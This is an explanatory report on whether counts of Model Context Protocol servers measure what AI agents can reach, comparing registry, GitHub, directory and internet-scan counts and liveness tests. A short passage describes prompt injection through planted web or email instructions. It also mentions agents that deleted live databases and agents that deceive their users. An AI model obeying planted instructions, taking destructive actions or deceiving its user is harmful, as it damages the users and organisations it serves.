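# Tool-Integration Counts as a Measure of What AI Agents Can Reach

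## What tool integrations are and what reach means

A tool is a function that an AI model can call to read data, compute something or change an outside system. A large language model on its own produces text. With one tool that searches a customer database and another that sends email, it can look up a customer and write to them. An AI agent is a model that uses tools in this way, often over many steps. A tool integration is the software that connects an agent to an outside system, such as a mailbox, a payment service or a robot.

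Since late 2024, many integrations have followed a common standard, the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Developers publish the programs they write for it, called MCP servers, on open lists, so the servers are easy to count. Within the protocol's first year, Anthropic, which released the protocol, reported 10,000 active servers. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) repeats this figure when introducing the protocol's growth. Using such a count to measure how much AI agents can reach requires several assumptions that can be wrong.

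### How a model calls a tool

The model runs nothing itself. In the arrangement that Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes, the model emits a structured request, the developer's application or Anthropic's own servers carry out the operation, and the result goes back into the conversation. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the exchange into five steps, with the weather in Paris as its example:

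1. The application sends the model the user's question together with a list of the tools on offer. Each entry has a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the inputs that the tool takes (here, a location).
2. The model replies with a tool call, which consists of the tool's name and the input "Paris".
3. The application runs its own code, for instance a query to a weather service.
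4. The application sends the output, 25 degrees, back to the model along with everything that came before.
5. The model writes its answer to the user, or it asks for another tool and the loop goes round again.

OpenAI's guide also mentions a tool that issues refunds, which works the same way as the weather tool. The two calls have the same form, although one reads a temperature and the other moves money. The model receives only the schema and the result, not the code that runs in between.

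The application therefore chooses which tools to offer with each request, and it can decline to run a call. Tool definitions take up part of the text that a model can process at once, and OpenAI bills for them as input, so developers have reason to limit how many they offer. OpenAI's guide suggests offering fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn and using a search tool to load the rest when the model needs them, so an agent with 300 tools may start a task with only a dozen loaded.

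### The Model Context Protocol and the other routes

Before MCP, developers wrote separate code for each pairing of an AI application with an outside service. David Soria Parra, an engineer at Anthropic, called this an "n×m" problem, according to GitHub's *MCP joins the Linux Foundation*. Connecting five assistants to forty services this way takes 200 separate integrations. With a shared protocol, it takes 45 pieces of software, one for each assistant and each service. MCP also created something to count, because a developer can now publish one server for a service and expect it to work with assistants from several companies.

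Soria Parra pitched the idea for the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to his colleague Justin Spahr-Summers in the summer of 2024 (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026, *Two Years of MCP Builders*). Anthropic released it on 25 November 2024 with ready-made servers for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and a few other systems (Anthropic, *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*). In December 2025 the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, a Linux Foundation fund that Anthropic, Block and OpenAI co-founded (Model Context Protocol, 2025, *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation*). Servers now exist for the music program Ableton Live, the 3D software Blender and robots up to the size of industrial machines.

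Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) distinguishes the host, the client and the server. The host is the AI application a person uses, such as a desktop assistant. It creates one client for each server and controls permissions and consent. The server offers the tools. A local server is a process on the user's machine. On launch day, Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described the first version as extra processes that the desktop app runs and talks to. A remote server answers requests over the internet.

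Under the current specification, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a client sends a `tools/list` request and receives the tools' names, descriptions and schemas. To use a tool, it sends a `tools/call` request with the tool's name and inputs. The host feeds the list into the five-step loop above, so MCP changes where the tools come from but not what the model does. Accounts written before July 2026 also describe an opening handshake between client and server. The maintainers removed it in the release announced in Model Context Protocol (2026), and each request now carries all the information the server needs.

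Agents can also reach outside systems in other ways. A connector is an integration that a user or administrator switches on inside an assistant to link it to a service such as a mailbox, often with a single login. In a direct API integration, a developer writes tools for one application that call the programming interface (API) of a service or internal system, and does not publish them. An agent-to-agent endpoint is a web address where one agent accepts tasks from another, and a file called an agent card describes it. The Agentic AI Foundation lists both MCP and A2A, a protocol for this purpose, among its projects.

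### Reach as a set

What an agent can touch depends on more than the systems at the far end. An assistant that can read a calendar and an assistant that can delete it are connected to the same system. So it helps to define an agent's reach as a set of triples:

$$R = \{(s, o, a) : \text{the agent can perform operation } o \text{ on system } s \text{ under authority } a\}$$

The system *s* is an outside service or machine, counted once however many integrations reach it. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study for the UK AI Security Institute covering some 177,000 public tools, gives an example. ChatGPT can get into one system, a user's Google Drive, through three integrations: a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with an access token.

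The operation *o* is what the agent can do there. A server rarely exposes everything that a service allows. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study of 116 official Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers whose tools exposed a median of 19% of the operations available in the underlying interface. A single tool can also allow many operations. One sample tool in the MCP specification accepts any database query, and such a query can read, alter or delete a table. That tool adds one to a tool count, the same as a tool that only tells the time.

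The authority *a* covers whose credentials the agent uses and under what conditions it can act. Sending mail as a trainee differs from sending it as the finance director, and sending after a person has clicked "approve" differs from sending freely. The specification lets a server return only the tools that the caller's permissions cover, so two people can query the same server and get different lists. A server therefore has no fixed reach, because reach depends on the agent, its setting and its credentials.

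A count of servers is a different kind of quantity. If server *i* opens the set of triples $R_i$, then an agent with *n* servers has

$$R = R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n$$

and a union does not grow the way a sum does. Each new server adds one to *n*. It adds to *R* only the triples that were not there before, which may be none (a fourth route to the same Drive with the same rights) or a vast number (a command line). Counting triples instead of servers would not fully repair this, because the total depends on how finely one cuts up the operations. Nor do all reaches line up on a scale. One agent can read every patient record in a hospital and another can pay invoices from a single account. Neither set contains the other, and to rank them someone has to judge what matters more.

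The definition is also incomplete because it treats triples one at a time, whereas an agent uses them in sequence. Reading a confidential contract and posting to a public website may each be harmless, but an agent that can do both can leak the contract.

### From a listing to a consequence

A publicly listed server must meet several conditions before it has any effect on the world, and it can meet the early ones and still fail a later one.

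| Link | What has to be true | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Listed | Someone has published an entry for the server | A company keeps its server private |
| Live | The server starts, or answers when a client tries to connect | The code no longer runs |
| Distinct | It leads to a system that no other entry covers | Five servers lead to one calendar service |
| Connected | A user or administrator has added it to an agent | The entry sits unused in a catalogue |
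| Authorised | Credentials and settings permit the operation | The login allows reading only |
| Used | The agent calls the tool | No task ever needs it |
| Consequential | The call changes or discloses something that matters | The call returns the time of day |

Each condition down to "distinct" leaves fewer entries than the one before. At "connected", the unit changes from servers, which a public list contains, to connections, which belong to particular people and organisations. One popular server may have a million connections while thousands of others have none. Multiplying the number of listings by the share that meets each condition therefore cannot produce an estimate of reach, however accurate those shares are.

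Under the definition, an agent has reach once it is "authorised". An agent with permission to delete files has that triple in its set even if it never deletes any. Whether a measure should include the last two links depends on its purpose. The economic effect of agents depends on use. For someone worried about an accident or an attack, an unused permission matters too, because the accident may be the first time anyone uses it.

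An integration count can overstate reach by including dead servers, duplicates and entries that nobody has connected, and understate it by missing tools that have no listing. The understatement may well be the larger error. Anthropic's guide attributes "the vast majority of tool-use traffic" to tools that developers define themselves to call their own applications' logic, and these need no registry entry. The guide gives no percentage and covers only Anthropic's platform, but Anthropic can see the traffic there. There is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out. Hobbyists can double the number of duplicate servers in a month while the reach of working agents barely changes, and a company can give its agents a command line without adding to any count.

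### An office assistant

In a hypothetical case, an employee has an AI assistant whose vendor offers 40 connectors. She has connected five: her mailbox, her calendar, the shared file store, the customer database and the team chat. The administrator lets the assistant write to the calendar and the chat but only read the other three. The assistant also has a browser that uses her logins.

Without the browser, and with "read" and "write" as the only operations, the five connectors give seven triples, five for reading and two for writing, all under her own account. The advertised figure is 40. If the vendor added 60 connectors to the catalogue, that figure would rise to 100, but there would still be seven triples.

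With the browser added back, the assistant can send mail from her address, because her webmail is open in it. The administrator had withheld that ability from the mailbox connector. The assistant can also open the travel booking site, the supplier portal and anything else that accepts her login, so nobody can list all the triples any more. None of these sites is among the 40 connectors. If the administrator switches the browser off, the assistant's reach falls from open-ended to seven triples, but the number of connectors on offer does not change.

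The figure of 40 is still useful. It shows how much the employee could add in a few minutes without anyone writing code, which an organisation deciding what to allow would want to know. It measures how easily reach could grow, which is separate from how far reach extends today.

### Why anyone wants the number

Tools limit what an agent can do directly. Stein calls this limit the action space and distinguishes it from the agent's autonomy (how far it proceeds without human direction) and the complexity of the goals it can pursue. Autonomy and goal complexity depend on the model and its configuration. An agent's tools also determine which systems its mistakes can affect. Stein points to agents in commercial use that deleted live databases, which they could do because they had tools for irreversible operations.

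An agent's tools limit misuse in a similar way. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email in the hope that an agent will read and obey them. An agent that can read the page but has no tool for sending money cannot send the attacker any. This limits only the agent's direct effects. As Stein grants, an agent without action tools can still deceive its user, and the user may then act on the deception with their own tools.

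Counting tool integrations is also practical because public lists of servers are open to any researcher or regulator, while AI companies hold the records of what their agents do and outsiders mostly do not see them. Servers sometimes appear on these lists before AI companies add similar tools to their own products. Stein found an unofficial Google Calendar server on GitHub, the code-hosting site, dated 5 December 2024. Anthropic added a calendar tool to its own assistant four months later, in April 2025, and OpenAI followed after eight months, in August. This is one successful example, and a fair test would also need to include GitHub servers that were not followed by similar product features. Stein also acknowledges that the downloads in his data do not show whether any agent went on to call the tool.

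## How public MCP servers are counted

Published totals for MCP servers in 2026 range from 640 to almost 150,000, and most of the difference comes from how people count. Some researchers count every entry in a registry. Others count GitHub repositories with code that mentions the protocol, or send requests across the internet and count the addresses that respond. The same piece of software can appear in all three counts or in only one.

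### Reading the official registry

Model Context Protocol (2025) announced the official registry as a preview on 8 September 2025, with open-source code so that others could build compatible lists. Anyone can publish an entry, which holds a name, a short description, and normally an installable package for a local server, the web address of a remote one, or both. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) collected the whole registry and found no tool definitions in any record, because the registry's format has no field for them. A count of registry entries therefore does not show how many tools exist or what they do.

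A program counts the entries by requesting one page of records at a time until it reaches the end. Each page comes with a cursor that marks where the next one begins. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports two such counts, which found 16,548 servers on 14 July 2026 and 24,135 on 22 August. Afsar's program also logs whether it reached the last page, so that nobody mistakes an interrupted run for a full count.

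*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) treats 29 remote endpoints as the complete remote population of the official registry. Afsar's August sweep found 12,004 remote-only servers, over 400 times as many. Either an early measurement date or a program that stopped after one page of results could produce a figure like 29.

Counting versions instead of servers is a subtler error. The registry returns one record for every published version of a server, and Kraishan's August 2026 harvest contained 72,606 records for 21,643 servers. Reporting the records as servers would multiply the total by 3.35. It would also give some developers far more weight than others, since 59% of servers had a single version and one had 1,159. The measured share of servers with a remote address would change too. Only 35.9% of Kraishan's version records declare one,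 compared with 54.8% of the servers in Afsar's late-August sweep, probably because developers of installable packages release new versions more often.

#### Do the two August figures agree?

Kraishan's 21,643 and Afsar's 24,135 differ by 2,492 servers, and Kraishan dates the harvest only to August. Growth between the two sweeps gives a way to test whether timing explains the gap:

$$\frac{24{,}135 - 16{,}548}{39 \text{ days}} \approx 195 \text{ servers a day}, \qquad \frac{2{,}492}{195} \approx 13 \text{ days}$$

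Counting back 13 days from 22 August gives 9 August, which falls within the right month. This estimate assumes steady growth, which can be checked against an independent count. Bharti's *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (2026) uses copies of the registry made every four hours, which contained 18,966 active servers on 28 July. A straight line between Afsar's sweeps predicts about 19,270 for that day, less than 2% higher. Including Bharti's count in the interpolation moves the estimated harvest date by only a day, to 10 August.

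So timing alone can account for the gap, even if the two programs defined a server the same way. The check would fail if the harvest were from, say, 20 August, because about 2,100 servers would then be missing.

#### What the growth consists of

Bharti's series starts on 30 April 2026 with 3,510 active servers. The registry had been open for 234 days by then, so it had gained about 15 servers a day on average. Over the next three months it gained about 174 a day. Developers may have started writing far more servers that spring, but a good part of the rise probably came from developers registering servers that already existed, since a GitHub search in June found many times more MCP repositories than the registry had entries.

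In April, five months after the protocol's first anniversary, the official registry had barely a third as many servers as the 10,000 active ones Anthropic had reported. Unless the registry had shrunk since that report, Anthropic's figure came from another source.

Few entries leave the registry. Of the 19,099 server names that appeared in Bharti's series, all but 133 were still active at the end. The registry count is therefore close to a running total of everything published there, although fewer than half of the 400 local servers that Afsar picked at random would start.

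The composition of the list changed quickly between Afsar's two sweeps:

| What the entry declares | 14 July 2026 | 22 August 2026 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local package only | 8,340 (50.4%) | 10,530 (43.6%) | 26% |
| Remote address only | 7,057 (42.6%) | 12,004 (49.7%) | 70% |
| Both | 852 (5.1%) | 1,224 (5.1%) | 44% |
| Neither | 299 (1.8%) | 377 (1.6%) | 26% |

Remote-only servers made up 65% of the net increase and overtook local ones, shifting the proportions by seven percentage points in under six weeks. Afsar cautions that two sweeps do not establish a trend, and the labels rely on what publishers declared. If the shift is real, it changes what the total means. The total combines software packages, which can each have any number of running copies, with remote entries, which each point to a single service that all its users share.

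The shift also reduces the share of servers that researchers can test by running them on their own computers. Afsar's test works on packages from npm, the main public repository for JavaScript software. The number of npm servers rose from 5,804 to 7,414 between the sweeps, but their share of the registry fell from 35.1% to 30.7%.

### Searching code repositories

Developers can put a server on GitHub without registering it. On 14 June 2026, Chidambaram and colleagues searched GitHub for 24 phrases, among them "model context protocol", "mcp server" and "mcp client". They left out "mcp" on its own because it also matches an unrelated project, Mod Coder Pack.

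GitHub returns at most 1,000 results for a query, and the phrase "mcp-server" alone matched 76,249 repositories. The researchers therefore split each query by creation date and by number of stars (the bookmarks that GitHub users give to projects) until every piece fell under the limit. They then filtered what they had:

| Step | Repositories left | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Search hits, without archived repositories | 325,580 | |
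| Merge repeated hits on one repository | 148,919 | 176,661 |
| Remove empty repositories | 144,626 | 4,293 |
| Remove those with no commit after creation | 143,694 | 932 |
| Remove those without a code file | 132,153 | 11,541 |
| Remove those inactive since before 2025 | 131,727 | 426 |
| Keep those with 3 stars, 3 contributors or 50 commits | 33,319 | 98,408 |

The first step only removes duplicate search results, since the average repository matched about two of the 24 phrases. The next four filters remove few repositories. The last filter has the largest effect on the count, discarding three-quarters of the repositories that reach it.

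A repository passes the last filter if it meets any one of the three thresholds. Stars indicate interest from other people, contributors indicate collaboration, and commits (saved changes to the code) indicate the amount of work. Chidambaram and colleagues required three contributors because two could be one person and an automated account. They chose 50 commits because the curve of surviving repositories bends at about there. From the same search results, requiring all three signals would have kept 3,703 repositories, while applying no threshold would have kept 131,727, more than 35 times as many. The choice of filter depends on a judgement about when a project is serious enough to count.

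Chidambaram and colleagues tested that judgement on 380 repositories drawn at random from the final set. Two of them examined the repositories independently and, after settling their disagreements, classed 96.8% as genuine. This is good evidence that the filter lets few toy projects through, but it doesn't show how many genuine projects the filter removed, because the sample included none of the 98,408 rejected repositories. Some of those must be useful servers. For example, a small server written in an afternoon for one company's database, which never needs to be changed, may have no stars and four commits.

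The filter is also harder for new projects to pass than for old ones. A repository created in May 2026 had only a few weeks to collect stars or commits, while one from March 2025 had more than a year. The number of new repositories in the filtered set peaks in March 2026, and the thresholds may explain part of the decline after that.

Many of the repositories that remain after filtering may not be servers. The search also picks up client software and larger projects that use MCP for one feature, and at least 384 of the repositories predate the protocol. One repository can also hold several servers. Kraishan fetched code for 14,353 registered servers from 13,051 repositories. Toeppe and colleagues, whose earlier dataset Chidambaram and colleagues review, checked each repository's dependency files, entry points and deployment settings to confirm that it held a working server, client or gateway.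 They ended up with 2,297 repositories. Their dataset is older and stricter, so the gap between 2,297 and 33,319 reflects both growth and method.

A star threshold would be severe on the official registry too. The median server in Kraishan's harvest had one star, and 7,156 had none.

#### Counting tools instead of servers

The registry does not list tools, so counting them without running the servers means finding them in source code. Kraishan's scanner recovered 69,027 tool declarations from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories. Some of the other repositories may have no tools, but the scanner probably missed tools in others because it read at most 40 files from each repository and programmers declare tools in many ways. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) sets out nine patterns in Python, TypeScript and Go alone, and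 a scanner that recognises only some of them will undercount tools. Filtering also affects the count. Stein's 177,000 tools come from the 19,388 servers that remained after 73,338 candidates were filtered.

### Adding up third-party directories

Private companies and volunteers listed servers before the official registry opened, and many still do. *Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol* draws on 17 marketplaces, a count that merges overlapping sources. The directories advertise their size. MCP Servers, for example, claims more than 9,800 "official and community" servers on its front page.

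*A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context* (Li and Gao, 2025) reports the largest total in the research literature on directories, 67,057 entries collected from six sources in late June and early July 2025. Li and Gao picked five directories from a list of 27 that were large, displayed all their servers and accepted submissions from users, and then added npm. Because npm has no category for MCP, they gathered every package with "mcp" in its name and kept those that depend on a known MCP programming library. Four of the six sources are indexes that only link to code held elsewhere. They supplied 52,539 of the entries, 99% of which led to GitHub.

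The figure of 67,057 is a count of directory entries. It appears to be the sum of the six lists, so a repository that three directories link to would be counted three times.

Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025) measured how much duplicate listings inflate such counts in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*. Between 26 July and 12 September 2025 they collected the listings of six markets, four of which Li and Gao had also used. They matched entries by GitHub address, then by similarity of name and description, author and licence, and had a person check doubtful pairs. The six markets' server lists had 47,426 entries in total, which merged into 16,950 servers, so a plain sum overstated the number by a factor of 2.8. If Li and Gao's sources overlapped to the same degree, their 67,057 entries would represent about 24,000 servers. This estimate is rough because Li and Gao's largest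 source, MCP Store, is not among the six markets.

#### What "valid" meant

Guo and colleagues then removed low-value entries. In their main text, they report 17,630 raw entries, including both servers and client programs, of which 8,656 (49.1%) were valid. In their results table, they list 17,313 raw entries and 8,401 valid ones (48.5%). They do not reconcile the two sets of figures, but about half the entries failed in both.

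An entry counted as valid only if its code repository passed a set of automatic rules. The rules excluded placeholders with an empty description file and a single initial commit, unchanged copies of other projects, unmodified templates, and projects whose last commit was more than 12 months old. Projects with fewer than five source files or no documentation went to review. When the researchers checked 500 entries by hand, they found that the rules had identified invalid servers with 93.5% accuracy.

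In this study, a "valid" repository is one that looks like a real project. No rule required the server to start, so a valid repository may not contain a working tool. The age rule could hardly have caught abandoned MCP servers, because the protocol was less than ten months old when the crawl ended, and any project the rule caught had last been changed before MCP's release.

The share of valid servers varied widely among the markets, from 26.4% at MCP Market to 43.4% at MCP.so and 74.8% at the small Cursor directory. The definition of "valid" affects the share at least as much as the choice of market. Li and Gao tested MCP.so's links a few weeks earlier and found that 6.75% were dead and almost none led to empty repositories. Over 90% of the market therefore passed their test, compared with 43.4% under the rules of Guo and colleagues.

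#### How far the markets overlap

Guo and colleagues give two figures for overlap as well. In one passage 41.9% of projects appear in more than one market and 6.9% in four or more, and in another the shares are 32.3% and 5.5%. Neither pair fits their own market totals. The valid entries of the six markets sum to 19,942, against 8,401 distinct projects, so the average project has 2.4 listings. But if 58.1% of projects were in one market, 35% in two or three and 6.9% in four to six, the average could not exceed

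$$0.581 \times 1 + 0.350 \times 3 + 0.069 \times 6 \approx 2.05$$

Repeated listings within a single market could explain the difference, or the matching may have worked differently for the two calculations. Either way, there is probably more duplication than the quoted percentages suggest. The duplication is also uneven, since MCP.so alone listed 89.1% of all the valid projects and the other five markets together added only about 900 more.

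### Scanning the internet

A scan can find MCP servers that nobody has listed. The scanning program contacts an address, sends the protocol's opening message and records whether it gets a proper MCP reply. Censys, a company that maps devices and services on the public internet, began scanning for MCP this way on 24 April 2026. Its *MCP Servers on the Internet* reports that it had found 12,520 services by 28 April and over 21,000 by 6 May.

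Most of the rise between those two numbers probably reflects servers that were already running. The scanner was new, as Censys (2026) noted in its release notes of 27 April, and was still working through the internet for the first time. If the whole rise were growth, more than 1,000 new services would have appeared each day, while the official registry was gaining fewer than 200. The later figure is the better estimate, though it came less than two weeks after scanning began.

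Censys counts each service that replies, and one machine can run many. The 12,520 services were on 8,758 internet addresses. One address hosted 177 of them and another hosted 141, and Censys takes both addresses to be gateways that pass requests to a pool of servers. The scan found 1,141 services that completed the exchange but offered no tools or data, while 42.6% had the same set of tool names as at least one other service. A scan also picks up fakes. One server appeared to be a company's production system and displayed what looked like API keys, but Censys concluded that it was most likely a decoy for attackers or a made-up test.

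Scans miss every local server and every server inside a company's private network. They may also miss servers that require a login before responding. This would be a serious gap, because *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* found that 63 of the 76 listed remote servers it could reach required credentials. The protocol dropped its opening handshake in July 2026, so scanners that rely on the handshake could also fail to recognise servers that support only the new version.

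Registries and scans overlap only partly. In late April 2026, Censys found 12,520 services, while the official registry had 3,510 active entries. Even if every entry was a remote server that Censys found, about 9,000 services would have had no entry of their own. Some of these are copies of the same registered software run by different people. The rest would be servers whose operators never published them, perhaps without realising that outsiders could reach them.

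Narrower searches find far fewer servers. SiliconANGLE's *Model Context Protocol security risks grow as unsecured servers appear* (December 2025) covered a report by the security company Bitsight, which put the number of servers exposed without any authorisation controls at roughly 1,000. That figure excludes exposed servers that had controls, so comparing it with the 21,000 would exaggerate the growth.

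Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, gathered candidate addresses from eleven sources, including security certificates, package repositories, directories and scanning services. The largest of four runs in July 2026 began with 4,110 candidates. Padilla counted a server as confirmed only if it completed the opening exchange, and set aside those that asked for a login. The runs confirmed 72, 140, 464 and 296 servers, a total of 972, but many servers turned up more than once. There were 640 distinct addresses, which Padilla presents as a conservative lower bound. Limits on the search explain much of the gap between 640 and 21,000. For example, the program took at most 500 results from each Censys query.

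Padilla also shows how easily readers can mistake what a number counts. The introduction attributes the 21,000 figure to "dedicated registries", but the paper later cites the same reference for it as an estimate from Censys scans. Someone who read only the introduction would think the figure counted published registry entries, when it counted addresses that responded to a scan.

### The counts side by side

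The newest full count of the official registry is Afsar's 24,135, from 22 August 2026. If the registry had kept growing by 195 servers a day, it would have held about 33,000 by 7 October, so the figure needs its date when quoted. Rows in the table that share a unit can serve as a rough time series, but the difference between counts in different units, such as April's 12,520 services and August's 24,135 entries, does not measure growth.

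| Date | Source | Unit | Filter | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2025 | Li and Gao | Directory entry, six sources | npm packages must use an MCP library | 67,057 |
| July–Sept 2025 | Guo and colleagues | Server or client, six markets | None | 17,630 (17,313 in their table) |
| July–Sept 2025 | Guo and colleagues | Server or client, six markets | Repository looks like a real project | 8,656 (8,401 in their table) |
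| Dec 2025 | Bitsight, via SiliconANGLE | Server exposed on the internet | No authorisation controls | About 1,000 |
| 28 April 2026 | Censys | Service that answers | Completes the MCP exchange | 12,520 |
| 30 April 2026 | Bharti | Official registry entry | Active | 3,510 |
| 6 May 2026 | Censys | Service that answers | Completes the MCP exchange | Over 21,000 |
| 14 June 2026 | Chidambaram and colleagues | GitHub repository | Matches a search phrase, not archived | 148,919 |
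| 14 June 2026 | Chidambaram and colleagues | GitHub repository | Has code and recent activity, meets one of three thresholds | 33,319 |
| 14 July 2026 | Afsar | Official registry entry | None | 16,548 |
| 15–24 July 2026 | Padilla | Internet address | Completes the MCP exchange without a login | 640 |
| 28 July 2026 | Bharti | Official registry entry | Active | 18,966 |
| August 2026 | Kraishan | Version of a registry entry | None | 72,606 |
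| August 2026 | Kraishan | Official registry entry | None | 21,643 |
| 22 August 2026 | Afsar | Official registry entry | None | 24,135 |

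## Servers that do not run, vanish or change

A developer can list a server in a registry or put its code on GitHub without running it, so counts from those sources include software that does not work. To check whether a server is live, a testing program installs and starts it or, if it is remote, contacts its web address. The program then completes the protocol's opening handshake and requests the tool list.

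An address may accept a connection although the program behind it is broken, and a server may complete the opening handshake but offer no tools. Studies differ in how far they test servers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) took candidate addresses from FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, and kept only those whose reply to the opening message had the structure the protocol requires. That check does not show that any tool works. A server with a tool for sending invoices would pass even if every attempt to send one failed, and calling the tool to test it might bill a real customer.

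### A random draw of 400 local servers

The best evidence on how many published servers start comes from Afsar, who drew a random sample of 400 and did nothing to help them run. The sample came from a list of 7,258 active servers in the official registry that developers had published on npm for local use. Afsar sorted the list and shuffled it with a random-number generator whose starting value is public, so anyone with the same list can repeat the draw and confirm that Afsar did not replace awkward servers with better ones.

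The program launched each package once, supplied no credentials, and never repaired or retried a server. The table gives the outcomes, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from Afsar's counts using Wilson's method.

| Outcome | Servers | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the handshake | 195 | 48.8% | 43.9–53.6% |
| Failed the handshake | 150 | 37.5% | 32.9–42.3% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% | 10.3–16.9% |
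| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% | 0.1–1.8% |

Across the whole frame, the first row corresponds to between 3,200 and 3,900 working servers. The 195 that started offered 2,766 tools. The median server had eight tools, but one had 300 and another had 122, together 15% of the total. An estimate of the number of live tools therefore depends heavily on whether a few very large servers start.

The intervals cover only random sampling error. Afsar calls 48.8% a lower bound on the share of servers that could ever start, because each server was tried only once and a brief network fault counted as a failure. A server that supports only the July 2026 version of the protocol, which has no handshake, would also have failed.

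Afsar concludes that missing credentials are not the main reason servers fail, because nearly three times as many did not start. The two groups are probably harder to tell apart than the table suggests, since a program that stalls while logging in to an outside service may print nothing about a missing key. Clawdbytes' *What i learned introspecting 922 npm mcp servers* (2026), a second-hand summary of an anonymous test, reports that 261 of the 922 servers hung at startup while connecting to the service behind them. Some of Afsar's 150 failures may likewise be working programs that were waiting for a login.

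#### Servers that need a key

The 53 servers that required credentials may matter more to a measure of reach than most of the 195 that ran. A server usually needs a key because it gives access to something private, such as a mailbox, a payment account or a company's customer records. A server that needs no key can usually reach only public services and the machine it runs on, though that machine may also hold a lot of private data. Microsoft's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* notes that many of the most popular servers connect to services that require authorisation, which hindered its automated survey. If all 53 would run with the right key, 62% of the draw would be live.

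Benchmark builders often remove such servers on purpose. *LiveMCPBench* (2025), a test of how well agents find and use tools, began with 5,588 server configurations from the directory MCP.so. Its builders removed those that depend on a key, checked that the rest worked, and finished with 70 servers. *LiveMCPBench* reports that most MCP servers need keys or third-party services, which seems to contradict Afsar's 13.3%. Both may be right, because many servers can start and list their tools without a key and return an error only when an agent calls a tool.

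#### Hand-picked servers and the rest of the registry

Afsar ran the same program on 24 hand-picked reference and popular servers, and 16 of them (66.7%) started. A hand-picked set should have a higher start rate, because people who compile one tend to include servers they have heard of and drop ones they cannot get working. The rate therefore partly measures how careful they were.

Afsar presents the gap of 17.9 percentage points as a measurement of this selection effect, but it is very rough because the hand-picked sample has only 24 servers. The 95% interval for their start rate runs from 46.7% to 82.0%, which overlaps the interval for the random draw. A selection effect near zero fits the data about as well as one of 35 points.

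The random draw was also limited to local npm servers, which made up only 30.7% of the registry in August 2026. It excluded remote servers, Python packages and container images. There is no basis for applying the 48.8% rate to the full registry, which would give about 11,800 live servers, because hosted services break for different reasons than npm packages do.

### How many remote servers answer

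*Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* tried to connect to 179 remote addresses, and 76 (42.5%) accepted within five seconds. Of the 179, 29 came from the official registry and 150 from Smithery, a company that hosts MCP servers and runs a directory of them. The Smithery addresses were those ranked 1 to 50, 201 to 250 and 1,001 to 1,050 by use.

Taking equal groups ensures that the sample includes obscure servers, but it also means that the overall reachable share of 42.5% describes neither directory. Of the sampled addresses, 20 of 29 (69.0%) from the official registry were reachable, compared with 56 of 150 (37.3%) from Smithery. The study gives June 2025 as its measurement date, which cannot be right for the 29 registry addresses because the official registry did not open until that September.

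Accepting a connection is also weak evidence that a server works. Of the 56 reachable Smithery servers, 53 responded with a sign-in request, which came from a gateway that Smithery runs in front of all of them. That response shows that the gateway works, but not whether the program behind it does. Only seven of the 179 addresses let the researcher complete the exchange and ask for tools without an account.

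#### Dependence on a few hosts

The study also looked at who carries the traffic for the 76 reachable servers. Sixty-five of them (85.5%) had addresses on the network of Cloudflare, a company that hosts and relays web services. To summarise this, the study used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists calculate by squaring each firm's share of a market and adding up the results:

$$\text{HHI} = \left(\tfrac{65}{76}\right)^2 + 3\left(\tfrac{3}{76}\right)^2 + 2\left(\tfrac{1}{76}\right)^2 \approx 0.736$$

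An index of 1 means that one firm has everything, and the study treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

Most of that concentration comes from the choice of sample. All 56 reachable Smithery servers share one Smithery domain. If they also share a network, it can only be Cloudflare's, as no other network in the sample has more than three servers. That leaves 20 servers from the official registry, nine of them on Cloudflare, and for these the index is

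$$\frac{9^2 + 3 \times 3^2 + 2 \times 1^2}{20^2} = 0.275$$

which is barely above the threshold and rests on very few servers.

Shared hosting can distort counts of live servers. A fault at one gateway can take every server behind it offline at once, so a survey run during the outage would show a sharp drop even if all the servers were back the next morning.

#### Twelve weeks of checks

Repeated tests avoid that problem. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 1,869 remote servers on Smithery once a week for three months. The share available fell from 72.7% in the first week to 52.0% in the twelfth. After subtracting servers that came back, the weekly loss averaged about 3% of those that worked at the start.

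Liu and colleagues trace the decline mainly to two errors, "Bad Request" (18.9%) and "Internal Server Error" (16.7%), and blame updates that left parts of the software incompatible. A "Bad Request" reply means that something at the address received the message and rejected it. This can also happen when a server has moved to a newer format and the tester has not, so some of these servers may have been working for up-to-date clients.

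### Gone after three days

Padilla's scans of the public internet showed a much faster loss. Of the 464 servers confirmed on 21 July 2026, 193 (41.6%) no longer answered as MCP servers on 24 July. At the rate Liu and colleagues found on Smithery, only a little over 1% would have disappeared in three days.

According to Padilla, many of these servers were never meant to last. Developers put up a preview of an unfinished version, run a server on a laptop that they later close, or have an automated test start one and shut it down minutes later. On this account, most of the missing servers had served their purpose rather than been abandoned, and similar ones may soon appear at other addresses.

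But the later scan probably missed servers that were still running. If servers were constantly coming and going, new ones should have replaced many of the 193, yet the later scan found only 25 that had been missing from the earlier one. Taken literally, the results mean that the number of public servers fell by more than a third between a Tuesday and a Friday, in a month when the official registry was growing by about 195 entries a day. The number of confirmed servers had already jumped from 140 to 464 between the previous two scans, although the list of candidate addresses grew by only 13%.

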